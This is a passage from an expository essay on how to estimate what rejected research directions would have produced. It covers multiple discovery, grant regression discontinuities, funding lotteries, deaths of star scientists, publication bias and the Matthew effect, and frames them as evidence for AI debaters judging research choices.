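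Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the citation network to find papers that later researchers use in similar ways. They checked 80 highly cited candidates in physics and found that 34 were independent discoveries. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. The 34 out of 80 measures how well the search works, not how common multiple discovery is in physics, because the method had already picked those papers as likely multiple discoveries.

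Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adapted this method to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Of 483,809 pairs of papers, 162 passed the filters as candidates, and only four of those were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics. The comparison is shaky because Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers and, to count a pair as genuine, required that neither paper cite the other, which would have excluded the J/ψ papers.

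Huang attributes the low number to AI researchers posting their papers online early, so a second team often reads the first team's work before finishing its own, and then cites it. Structural biologists don't share their work until publication, so their duplicated efforts show up as races. If this is right, an open field could have just as many potential rediscoverers as a secretive one but fewer recorded multiples, and a low count in AI would be weak evidence about p.

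### When scientists could not read each other

Wars provide a rough test, because they stop scientists from reading each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended, whereas if science followed a fixed path, the two sides should have kept finding the same things. The divergence stopped after the war, but the two sides didn't fully converge again.

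The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose study Clancy also describes, found that Soviet mathematicians had developed whole areas that Americans had largely neglected. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold started the field of symplectic topology. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

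This is good evidence that isolated communities choose different directions, but weaker evidence that either side missed the most important results. Wartime governments also change what scientists work on, so some of the divergence may reflect different needs. When Soviet mathematics reached the United States, the number of American papers and their citations didn't change much, perhaps because the biggest ideas had already reached Americans or they had found them independently. Clancy suggests checking this by taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country and counting how many had an American counterpart.

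### The Navier–Stokes dispute

It can be hard to establish that two discoveries were independent, even when both teams are alive and the records are only days old. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reports that the announcement came 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two results were closely related, and anyone compiling a list like Simonton's would be tempted to add them.

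*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, with heavy use of AI tools including OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It launched its agents on all the open ones, and they had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

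OpenAI denies using that work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system in any way. Those two months were only part of a project that had lasted almost a year. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company had earlier said it couldn't rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models. The article also reports that there is no evidence the pair's private work trained the model behind the proof.

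If OpenAI is right about all of this, its agents found the proof without the pair's drafts. But its decision to look for one was not independent, because the company says the rumours helped inspire the effort. Hearing that a famous problem has been solved is useful even without details of the method. For someone studying research-direction decisions, the choice of problem is what matters, and nobody could learn about that choice by comparing the two finished proofs.

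Who deserves credit is also a separate question from whether the discovery would have been made anyway. OpenAI's other stated reason for starting was that its model had improved, so it might well have tried the same problems within a few months regardless. If so, p was high for this discovery. AI agents may raise p most for famous, clearly stated problems like these, because they are easy to list and give to a machine.

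### Inevitable from what starting point?

People who make the same discovery have usually read the same papers, learned the same methods and come to see the same problem as important. Buckmaster, for instance, attributes much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A multiple discovery is therefore evidence that a result was likely from a particular starting point, but not that scientists had to reach that starting point.

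Philosophers who defend the contingency of science focus on this gap. Andrew Pickering argued that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks. In his account, physicists' choices about which experiments to build and which puzzles to pursue shape the evidence they later have, so different choices could have led to different instruments and theories that supported each other. Pickering later edited a book on the contingency of science with Léna Soler and Emiliano Trizio.

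Critics fairly object that nobody has produced this alternative physics, which is a very large example of Y(B). But no individual could produce it. Thousands of people spent decades building the physics we have, and a serious rival would presumably need a similar effort.

The history of computing gives some support to each side. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately defined what it means for a problem to be computable, Church with a system of symbols called the lambda calculus and Turing with an imaginary machine. Turing then showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. Mathematicians who had asked this question would probably have found the answer before long. But Li and colleagues, though confident in inevitability, accept that Church's framework could have become dominant. A field's framework affects which problems its members find natural to work on next.

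The rates from patents and proteins measure how replaceable a team is when others want the same result. They are a reasonable guide for a laboratory considering whether to join a crowded race. When a laboratory opens a question nobody else is asking, there are no races from which to estimate a rate, and 2 to 3% a year may be far too high.

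## Can any study show what the rejected direction would have produced?

Once a laboratory has chosen direction A, no study can observe Y(B), the result if it had chosen direction B. But economists have found cases where something close to chance decided which of many similar projects won a grant, lost a leader or began in a well-placed city. They can then use the results of the unaffected projects to estimate what would have happened to the affected ones, and vice versa. The estimate is an average over many projects, and how much it helps with a single choice between directions depends on what chance changed.

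### Just above and just below the funding line

An agency that ranks its applicants has to stop paying somewhere. The firms ranked second and third may be almost equally good, but if the money runs out after two awards, only one of them gets a grant. A regression discontinuity design compares projects on either side of this line, while allowing for the tendency of better-ranked projects to do better anyway. A sudden jump in results at the line is the estimated effect of the grant:

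E[ Yᵢ(grant) − Yᵢ(no grant) | project i is near the line ]

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied this design to a US Department of Energy programme that gives research grants to small firms. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports a rise from 10% to 19%. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), which used data on more than 4,500 firms, found that an award of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250%, and its revenue by 15%. The officials who ranked the firms didn't know where the cutoff for awards would fall, so they couldn't deliberately rank a favoured firm just above it.

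These are large effects for nine months of funding. But Y(no grant) is the result for a similar firm without the money, not the result of backing a different technology. Officials first pick a topic, such as "Solar Powered Water Desalination", and Howell then compares only firms that entered the same competition. Comparing them can show what a desalination grant does for a desalination firm, but not whether the department should have run a competition on something else. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, similarly complain that the wider literature has examined what grants do for scientists' careers much more than how they shape the direction of research.

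The estimate also applies only near the funding cutoff. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if the agency had drawn different reviewers. That is good for the design, because chance has a lot to do with who wins. But a grant may do less for an outstanding project that another funder would have supported anyway.

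Researchers who use this design also have to track people who stop applying. In RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, which covers more than 100,000 applications, scientists who had won funding applied more often later. A study that followed only people still applying would therefore compare most winners with unusually persistent losers.

One experiment by the US Air Force comes closer to the question of direction. Its usual competitions specify the technology it wants, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that winning an open competition raised the chances that the military would adopt the technology and that the firm would attract venture capital.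 Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. The two types of competition attracted different firms, but open awards also had more positive effects among firms that entered both. This is decent evidence about who should choose the direction, but it doesn't show what any particular firm would have achieved with a different idea.

### Rejected work that went ahead anyway

Occasionally a funder supports projects it would normally have rejected. Wang describes how extra stimulus money allowed the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 grants below its usual funding cutoff, alongside 458 above it. The lower-ranked grants were shorter and smaller, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the higher-ranked grants. This suggests that the institute had been turning away useful work, though it doesn't prove that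 the two groups were equally good.

Conference papers offer a larger sample, because the research is already finished when a paper is rejected. Wang examined which of 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, the machine-learning conference, the organisers should have accepted if they had a few more places. One idea, the "golden ticket", lets a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel. With extra places equal to 10% of the accepted papers, the papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than those chosen by golden ticket. The golden ticket did about as well as a lottery.

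Wang could test these rules only because the rejected work existed, and could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers. If the laboratory turns down B, it will have no paper on B whose citations it can track.

### Drawing lots

With a funding lottery, researchers don't have to assume that projects just above and just below the funding line are alike. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013. Reviewers draw up a shortlist, and the council picks the winners from it at random. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43), so the grants could have reduced the number of papers by a third or raised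 it by 39%. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told HERC, an Oxford centre for health economics, that the results were inconclusive but that the study was an important proof of concept.

Some of the losers may have found money elsewhere. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the events a trial has to plan for. If it happens often, the trial compares the grant with the losers' next-best arrangement instead of with no funding.

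Stafford and colleagues also warn that a trial may need far more projects than funders expect. A call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate produces only ten awards to follow, and exceptional advances are very rare. Suppose one project in 20 leads to a major result without a grant, and one in ten does with it. A trial would need about 580 projects in each group, or 1,160 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting even this doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would then have to wait for the major results to appear.

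The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger lottery since 2022. About 60% of its applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says the trial will now run until 2028, partly because three years was too short to see the research outcomes of grants that last up to two years. The number of applicants rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Introducing a lottery can therefore change the pool of projects whose average outcome the researchers are trying to measure.

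Austria's 1000 Ideas programme funds risky research through a lottery for grants of €50,000 to €175,000. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that an evaluation by Technopolis, a consultancy, found more variation in citation outcomes than among conventionally funded projects. About a quarter of the award holders said they had failed to achieve their original objectives. A programme for risky research should produce more varied outcomes, but the citation comparison was between two programmes with different rules and grant sizes, so the lottery may not be the cause.

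None of these lotteries assigned research directions. Applicants had already chosen their topics, and the draw decided only who got money. If winners working on topic A later did better than winners working on topic B, the difference could easily come from the kinds of people who choose A.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied a much bigger disturbance to a field, the premature deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. For each of the scientist's recent papers, they used keywords and other text to collect the papers closest to it in subject, and called that set a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. In essence, the calculation is

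effect = (change after a star's death) − (change over the same period where the star lived)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that both groups share, such as the general growth of science. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase in non-collaborators' papers was largest, at 38%, in the most-cited 1%, and there was no increase in the bottom quarter. Many of the new authors came from other fields. They worked on mainstream questions in the subfield but drew on different earlier research.

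Of these designs, this one probably comes closest to revealing a suppressed direction. While the star was alive, the outsiders' papers were part of an alternative that nobody could observe, but some of them appeared after the star died. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, and think the prospect of challenging a luminary was itself enough to deter them.

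The result is still the average effect of losing a person, not the effect of choosing the outsiders' approach over the star's. Azoulay and colleagues left the star's own papers out of the counts so that the death would not automatically lower them. This is sensible for studying how everyone else reacts, but the comparison then omits whatever the star would have published next, so it can't show whether the subfield was better off overall. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying the figures to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics.

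### One discovery in two cities

Researchers can study the effect of place by looking at discoveries made independently in more than one place. Bikard compares these to human twins, because if the same idea appears in two environments, differences in what happens to it later must come from the environments. He searched for pairs by looking for papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. According to Clancy, this produced 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

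In August 1998, for example, teams in Boston and Dallas reported in the same issue of the journal *Cell* that the protein BID carries a death signal inside cells. Companies near Boston were working on related technology, while Dallas was far from any cluster of such companies, and patents cited the Boston paper more often. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, repeated this comparison for 313 papers reporting 146 discoveries. They found that a paper from outside a relevant cluster was about 10% less likely to be cited in a company's patent than a paper on the same discovery from inside one, even after accounting for the distance between the scientists and the company.

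Comparing twin papers is a clever way to separate a discovery's content from its location, but it holds the research constant. The laboratory needs to change the research and hold the team and place constant. Bikard also points out in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* that nobody observes an opportunity unless somebody takes it. Twin papers exist only for opportunities that at least two teams took. The main analysis also had to drop 588 papers about discoveries that no company's patent had cited, so the 10% applies only to discoveries that industry found useful.

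### From many small grants to one large choice

The laboratory might try to assemble its missing comparison from studies like these. Write Y(0) for the result if its team worked on neither direction. Then

Y(A) − Y(B) = [ Y(A) − Y(0) ] − [ Y(B) − Y(0) ]

A funding-line study of grants in A's field estimates something like the first bracket, and a similar study in B's field estimates something like the second. Average effects of 5 and 3 would not be enough to conclude that A is better by 2.

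Scaling up either estimate to a large project would be a mistake, because both are for modest projects near a funding line, and the effects may not grow in proportion to the money. In Howell's data, second-stage grants of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar than first-stage grants. That comparison is weaker, because each competition had too few second-stage applicants to compare those just above and below the funding line. A laboratory's commitment of 20 researcher-years is even less like the projects in the data.

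The average effect would be 5 if every project gained 5, but also if five projects in 100 gained 100 each and the rest gained nothing. Studies of this kind never observe the same project both with and without its grant, so they can't identify which projects gained. The laboratory will carry out one project, and most of a debate about A and B would concern the details that make that project unlike the average. The average is still part of I, the information available at the time, and a debater should use it as a starting estimate, then adjust it up or down for those details.

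### Interference between directions

All these designs also require that treating some projects does not affect the untreated ones. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and in research it is hard to avoid. When a funder backs A, people may leave B to work on it, or researchers on B may borrow A's tools. What B produces without a grant then depends on whether A received one.

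Suppose A and B would each produce 10 if neither had a grant, and a funder then backs A:

| Effect of the grant | A produces | B produces | Apparent effect (A − B) | True total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 4 and its findings help B by 3 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| A gains 4 by hiring people who would have produced 4 for B | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The apparent effect is far too small in the first case and far too large in the second. A lottery wouldn't help, because it only makes the groups alike at the start and doesn't keep them separate afterwards.

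Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants to small firms from the Department of Energy, whose grants Howell also studied. Using differences in how states topped up the grants, they estimate that for every patent a recipient produces, others who benefit from the research produce three more. Many of these are in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were meant to support. Some of Howell's losing firms may therefore have benefited from the winners' research, which would make the measured effect of a grant too small.

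Azoulay and colleagues reasonably removed comparison subfields that were directly related to those of the dead scientists. But if an outsider who moved into a dead scientist's subfield would otherwise have written a paper in one of the remaining comparison subfields, the move adds a paper to the first and takes one from the second, so the gap grows by two. This probably has little effect on the estimate, because there were ten times as many comparison subfields. The estimate still doesn't count the missing paper as a loss.

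Researchers can contain some of the interference by comparing whole fields instead of single projects. But this leaves them far fewer units to compare, and tools and people can still move between fields.

### What the laboratory could randomise

The laboratory could run an experiment with small exploratory grants. Suppose it finds two extra researcher-years, enough for 24 one-month projects. Before each month, a researcher prepares one proposal in A and one in B, and a random draw decides which goes ahead. The draw is set up so that each direction gets 12 months. Unlike the funding lotteries, this would randomise the direction itself.

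The laboratory would learn how A and B compare after a month's work by its own staff. If σ is the standard deviation of the results, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

σ √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.41σ

so a difference smaller than about 0.8σ could easily be due to chance. The researchers would also talk to each other, and a good month on A might improve the next one on B. Most importantly, a direction that needs a year of groundwork would look bad however valuable it might become. The pilots would be useful evidence for the debaters, particularly if one direction turned out to have an obvious obstacle, but they wouldn't reveal what either direction would produce in the end.

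The main agenda is different, because either direction needs the whole team. The laboratory could toss a coin between A and B, which would prevent favouritism, but it would have one result and nothing to compare it with. If 40 laboratories agreed to draw lots, with 20 assigned to each direction, they could estimate the average difference in results. But that estimate would reflect A's value when 19 other laboratories are also working on it, which may be much lower than its value to a laboratory working alone.

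Drawing lots also sacrifices expected value when the laboratory already has reason to prefer one direction. If A is worth 10 on average and B is worth 6, as in the earlier example, tossing a coin yields 8 on average, 2 less than choosing A. Howell notes that administrators are usually reluctant to run experiments even on grant programmes, where each award is a small part of the budget. In a laboratory, each toss would decide what everyone works on for two years.

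## What is lost when abandoned directions leave no record?

Economists could study grants and lotteries because funders kept lists of the projects that lost. Nobody keeps such a list for research directions in general. People who want to learn from past choices mostly find directions that succeeded, so they are prone to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted.

Suppose researchers try 1,000 directions. They pursue 800 of them through years of disappointing results and give up sooner on the other 200. Each direction has a 2% chance of success either way.

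| | Directions | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| Flexible | 200 | 4 | 196 |

Historians then write about the 20 successes, and in 16 of them the researchers refused to give up. Persistence looks like the cause. But stubborn researchers account for 80% of the successes only because they account for 80% of the attempts, and readers would need to know about the 980 failures to see that. The correct comparison divides the ratio of successes by the ratio of attempts:

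(16 / 4) ÷ (800 / 200) = 1

Success stories can show what share of successes came from people who refused to give up, but not how often refusing to give up leads to success. Suppose researchers pursue 800 directions stubbornly and 200 flexibly. If both kinds are equally likely to succeed, about 80% of the success stories will be about stubborn people. Persistence could even lower the chance of success without anyone noticing. If stubborn directions succeeded 1.5% of the time and flexible ones 2.5%, there would be 12 stubborn successes and five flexible ones, so 71% of the stories would still be about people who refused to give up.

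A research direction can go missing in three main ways: researchers try it and never publish the results, a funder refuses to pay for it, or nobody thinks of it.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Missing results are easiest to count when somebody listed the studies before the results came in. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme, runs survey experiments for researchers selected by competition. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 of its experiments from 2002 to 2012. About 60% of the experiments that strongly supported their hypotheses were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, meaning that most or all of the hypotheses were not supported. Strong results outnumbered null ones by nearly two to one in the full set, but by more than five to one among the published experiments.

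Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so no journal had the chance to reject them. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought their result had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other work. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, so readers never saw the stronger evidence against those hypotheses.

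These rates may not apply to other fields. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys suggesting that the bias is greater in some social sciences than in the biomedical or physical sciences.

Newer evidence from economics complicates the idea that results go missing mainly because they are null. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) searched for the results of 5,048 hypotheses from 317 trials, eight or nine years after the researchers registered them. On average, 58% of a trial's hypotheses had no available result, but 64% of the results they found were null. They then sent some of the researchers a partly completed report and asked them to fill in the rest. This raised the available share by about six percentage points, and the new results were null about as often as the old ones.

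The two studies count different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Franco and colleagues classified whole experiments, while the economists counted individual hypotheses, and a paper built around one positive finding can easily report a dozen null ones. The economists also learned why 653 of the hypotheses had no result. For about half of them, there were no data to analyse, because the intervention had failed or never happened, or nobody had collected the data. A project that collapses this way usually leaves less of a record than one that ends with a null result. The study's 2024 plan, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, excluded trials that the team already knew had never gone ahead, so the study probably understates how often projects collapse.

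Some unpublished results do reach other scientists privately. In *Current practices in sharing null results*, a survey of 11,069 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature, 53% had worked on a project with mostly null results. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some way, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. *The state of null results*, from the same publisher, describes a researcher who built a grant proposal around disabling a gene in mice, then learned privately of an unpublished finding that this had no visible effect on the embryos. An AI system that relied on published papers would miss such findings, which a scientist with the right contacts could use to avoid wasting a grant.

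Companies leave even less evidence about abandoned projects. Estimates of the share of innovation projects that fail wholly or partly range from 40% to 90%, and surveys often record only whether a firm has abandoned any project, not how many or why.

### Drugs that fail in public

Drug development is an exception, because US companies have to register clinical trials before the trials begin. Since 2007 they have also had to disclose the results of some trials. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), this change let competitors see detailed outcomes, when before they had learned only that a trial had started or stopped.

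Companies change their research plans when a rival's project fails publicly. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drugs in phase II trials, typically the first major test of whether a drug works. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects when a rival's drug that used the same technology for the same disease failed. If the failed drug used the same technology for a different disease, the increase was 18%. Krieger estimates that learning from these failures led companies to move more than $2 billion to other research. Without a record of the failures, much of that money would presumably have gone into drugs with the same flaws.

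Even when required to report drug trial results, companies report successes more reliably than failures. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that after a 2017 rule tightened the requirements, the share of unsuccessful phase II trials with reported results rose from 60% to 75%, and the share of successful ones from 85% to 92%. Publicly funded researchers also break the rules. Heidt's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* describes a government review of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2019 and 2020, which found that only about half of the scientists had recorded their results properly.

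Better records may lead companies to wait for their rivals' results before running their own trials. If every company waits, there will be fewer failures to learn from. After the 2017 rule, the median phase II trial took about 900 days instead of 700, and companies were slower to move from phase I to another trial. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from one another. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but they also found that companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished without reporting. This pattern appeared only after 2017.

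The registries also begin with human trials. When a company drops an idea in the laboratory, it may leave no public trace.

### Refused proposals and ideas nobody had

A declined proposal can disappear before it produces a result to publish. In *Limiting “Garbage Can” Bias*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) asked researchers what happened to 437 proposals that TESS had declined. The researchers had pursued 74% of these anyway and dropped the rest. TESS has accepted roughly 14% of proposals over its history, so if these answers are typical, every 100 proposals lead to about 14 funded experiments and 22 abandoned ideas. Researchers with more time for research were more likely to continue, but those with larger research budgets were not.

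This is a fairly low rate of loss, but survey experiments are unusually easy to run some other way. A researcher turned down by TESS can often buy a cheaper sample, whereas a laboratory that turns down direction B can't expect its staff to find another 20 researcher-years for it. The true rate may also be higher, because TESS proposals are not public and Moniz and colleagues had to rely on the applicants. Only 61% responded, and people who had dropped an idea may well have been less inclined to answer.

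No archive could include research directions that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the equivalent difficulty for scientific theories the problem of unconceived alternatives. Konstantinou's *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (2022), a seminar handout, explains that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors. This works only if the correct theory is among those considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the accepted ones. Some philosophers reply that scientists can still trust selected parts of their theories even if better theories remain undiscovered.

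Stanford's problem is milder for a laboratory comparing directions A and B. Stanford is concerned with whether a theory is true, which eliminating its known rivals can't establish. The laboratory only needs to know which direction is better, and an unknown direction C doesn't change that comparison. But if there is a 40% chance that some unconsidered direction is better than both, even a debate that proved A better than B would leave at most a 60% chance that A is the best use of the team, and a debater rewarded only for defeating B has no reason to look for C.

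### Neural networks after the 1960s

Neural networks are the best-known example of a direction that most researchers abandoned and later revived. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify inputs by adjusting the weight of each one. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be 0 or 1, the simplest perceptron outputs "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

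where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such machines have strict limits. For example, no choice of weights makes this perceptron output "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise. For it to output "yes" for either input alone, both weights must be greater than t, so their sum must be greater than 2t. For it to output "no" when both inputs are 0, t can't be negative, so the sum is also greater than t. The perceptron therefore outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

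Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves this problem, but researchers didn't yet have a good general way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert expected extensions of the perceptron to be sterile too, but this was a judgment about future research that their proofs did not establish.

According to what became the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, found that researchers could reasonably interpret the technical arguments in different ways. He argues that the official interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules for manipulating symbols, whose supporters were establishing it as the legitimate way to do AI, with its own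 funding and authority. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites a former research director at the Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt, on how much more the US defence agency ARPA spent on symbolic AI. The official history changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

This case is good evidence that a field can treat a direction as refuted when the proofs cover only part of it, but much weaker evidence that abandoning neural networks was a serious mistake. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks could not have worked 20 years earlier because the necessary hardware would have been unaffordable. Nobody can observe what another decade of generous funding would have produced.

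People cite this case because the direction revived, so it also can't show how many other abandoned directions deserve another try. If researchers abandoned 1,000 directions and five recovered, people arguing for persistence would keep pointing to those five. Neural network research also left an unusually good record, including Rosenblatt's papers and a book of proofs about the networks' limits, so later researchers had something to return to. Minsky seems to have seen the value of such records, since his interviews for Web of Stories include a segment titled "Why we should publish failures in AI research".

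### The precedents a debater can find

Language models learn the history of research largely from published text, so what they learn has the same gaps. Curry and colleagues warn that training AI models on incomplete data can worsen the problem of missing null results.

Suppose the debater for A admits that early results were poor but points out that the same was true of neural networks and of inhibin, a hormone that most researchers gave up on for decades. Both precedents are real, and the judge has probably read about them, which makes the argument more persuasive. To respond with precedents, the debater for B would need examples of directions that researchers pursued just as stubbornly without success, and few of those are famous enough for a judge to recognise.

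Debate relies on the opponent to expose a misleading argument, but neither debater can reveal evidence that nobody wrote down. Making both debaters more capable doesn't help much if they learned from the same incomplete record. Any capable debater for B can still point out survivorship bias and ask how many stubborn efforts failed. This weakens A's precedents, but the judge still has no estimate of how often persistence works.

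Counting published failures would not solve this either. If 20 of the 1,000 directions succeed and 980 fail, and they are published at the TESS rates of 60% for strong results and 20% for null ones, the literature will contain 12 successes and 196 failures. The apparent success rate would then be 5.8%, nearly three times the true 2%. A debater that knew both publication rates could correct for this, but nobody has measured them for large research agendas.

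### Archives of failed research

Several recent proposals would put more failures on the record. Curry and colleagues suggest that funders ask for a one-page summary of null findings and share it with reviewers of later applications. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed requiring a publication or other public disclosure from every US federal research grant. In *When goodbye comes too soon*, Hagenauer, Winham and colleagues (2025) advise scientists whose projects end early, a common problem after that year's US funding cuts. They recommend releasing data, methods and single experiments separately, since some repositories can publish them within days.

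The NIH is developing a searchable record called LitCoin. According to Cure's *Science Has a Problem With Unreported Findings, and NIH Is Testing Fixes* (2026), a researcher submits a short abstract through a journal, software extracts the claims, and these join the record once the journal accepts the paper. This could make published null results much easier for people and AI systems to find. But most of the null results from TESS disappeared because nobody wrote them up, so LitCoin will miss many failures unless the short abstract format persuades researchers to report them.

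Failures are easier to record in automated AI research, because software runs the experiments and can log every one. *Negative Result Repository*, an undated proposal, describes a system that runs more than 100 experiments a night, about 85% of which crash or are discarded. The system keeps one line for each, with a score and a brief description of the change. The paper proposes preserving these failures in a form that later systems can learn from. Such a log would take little effort to keep, but it would cover only experiments within a direction that somebody had already chosen.

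Refused proposals are harder to collect. Failure Archive, a small open website, accepts failed ideas as well as failed projects and asks contributors to record the hypothesis, the point of failure and the main misunderstanding. It depends on volunteers, but funders already have the refused proposals and the reviewers' reasons. Applicants might reasonably object to publishing them because a rival could take an idea they are still pursuing. Moniz and colleagues found that most researchers continue with a refused idea. Waiting ten years before publication would remove much of that risk.

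## Can endorsing a direction make it succeed?

Even a complete archive of failed research would be hard to interpret, because some directions fail only for lack of support. A funder that endorses a direction usually supplies money, people and attention, which make success more likely. If the direction succeeds and the funder treats this as proof that it chose well, it is relying on a self-fulfilling evaluation, which is an assessment that helps cause the result people later use to check it.

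Suppose two equally good directions each have a 30% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it. A judge picks one by tossing a coin, and the funder backs it.

| | Unfunded direction succeeds | Unfunded direction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Funded direction succeeds | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| Funded direction fails | 3.5% | 66.5% |

The two results differ in 32% of cases (28.5% plus 3.5%). In 89% of those cases the funded direction is the one that succeeded, so the coin-tossing judge looks very perceptive. If f is the chance of success with funding and u the chance without it, the share of differing cases in which the judge looks right is

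f(1 − u) / [ f(1 − u) + u(1 − f) ]

If nobody pursues the unfunded direction at all, u is zero and the share is 100%.

A judge with consistently bad taste does almost as well. Suppose direction B is better than A, with a 40% chance of success if funded and 7% if not, while A still has 30% and 5%. Among cases where only one direction succeeds, a judge who always picks B looks right in 93%, and one who always picks A looks right in 85%. The useful comparison is between the 40% and the 30%, but it requires a second judge who faced the same choices with the same budget.

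The success is still real. A drug that works is useful however the funder chose it, but its success is weak evidence that the funder chose well.

### Credit for the already famous

Endorsement can also make a direction look more successful without improving the research. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) defines it as eminent scientists receiving a great deal of recognition for a contribution while unknown scientists receive little for a comparable one.

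One of his examples is a pair of papers that Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby worked on together and published in the same issue of a journal. Hubby was the senior author of the first, which described a method, and Lewontin of the second, which applied it. Other scientists cited the first about 310 times and the second about 525. Lewontin and Hubby thought the difference arose because Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read the papers. That is plausible, though some readers may have cared more about the results than the method.

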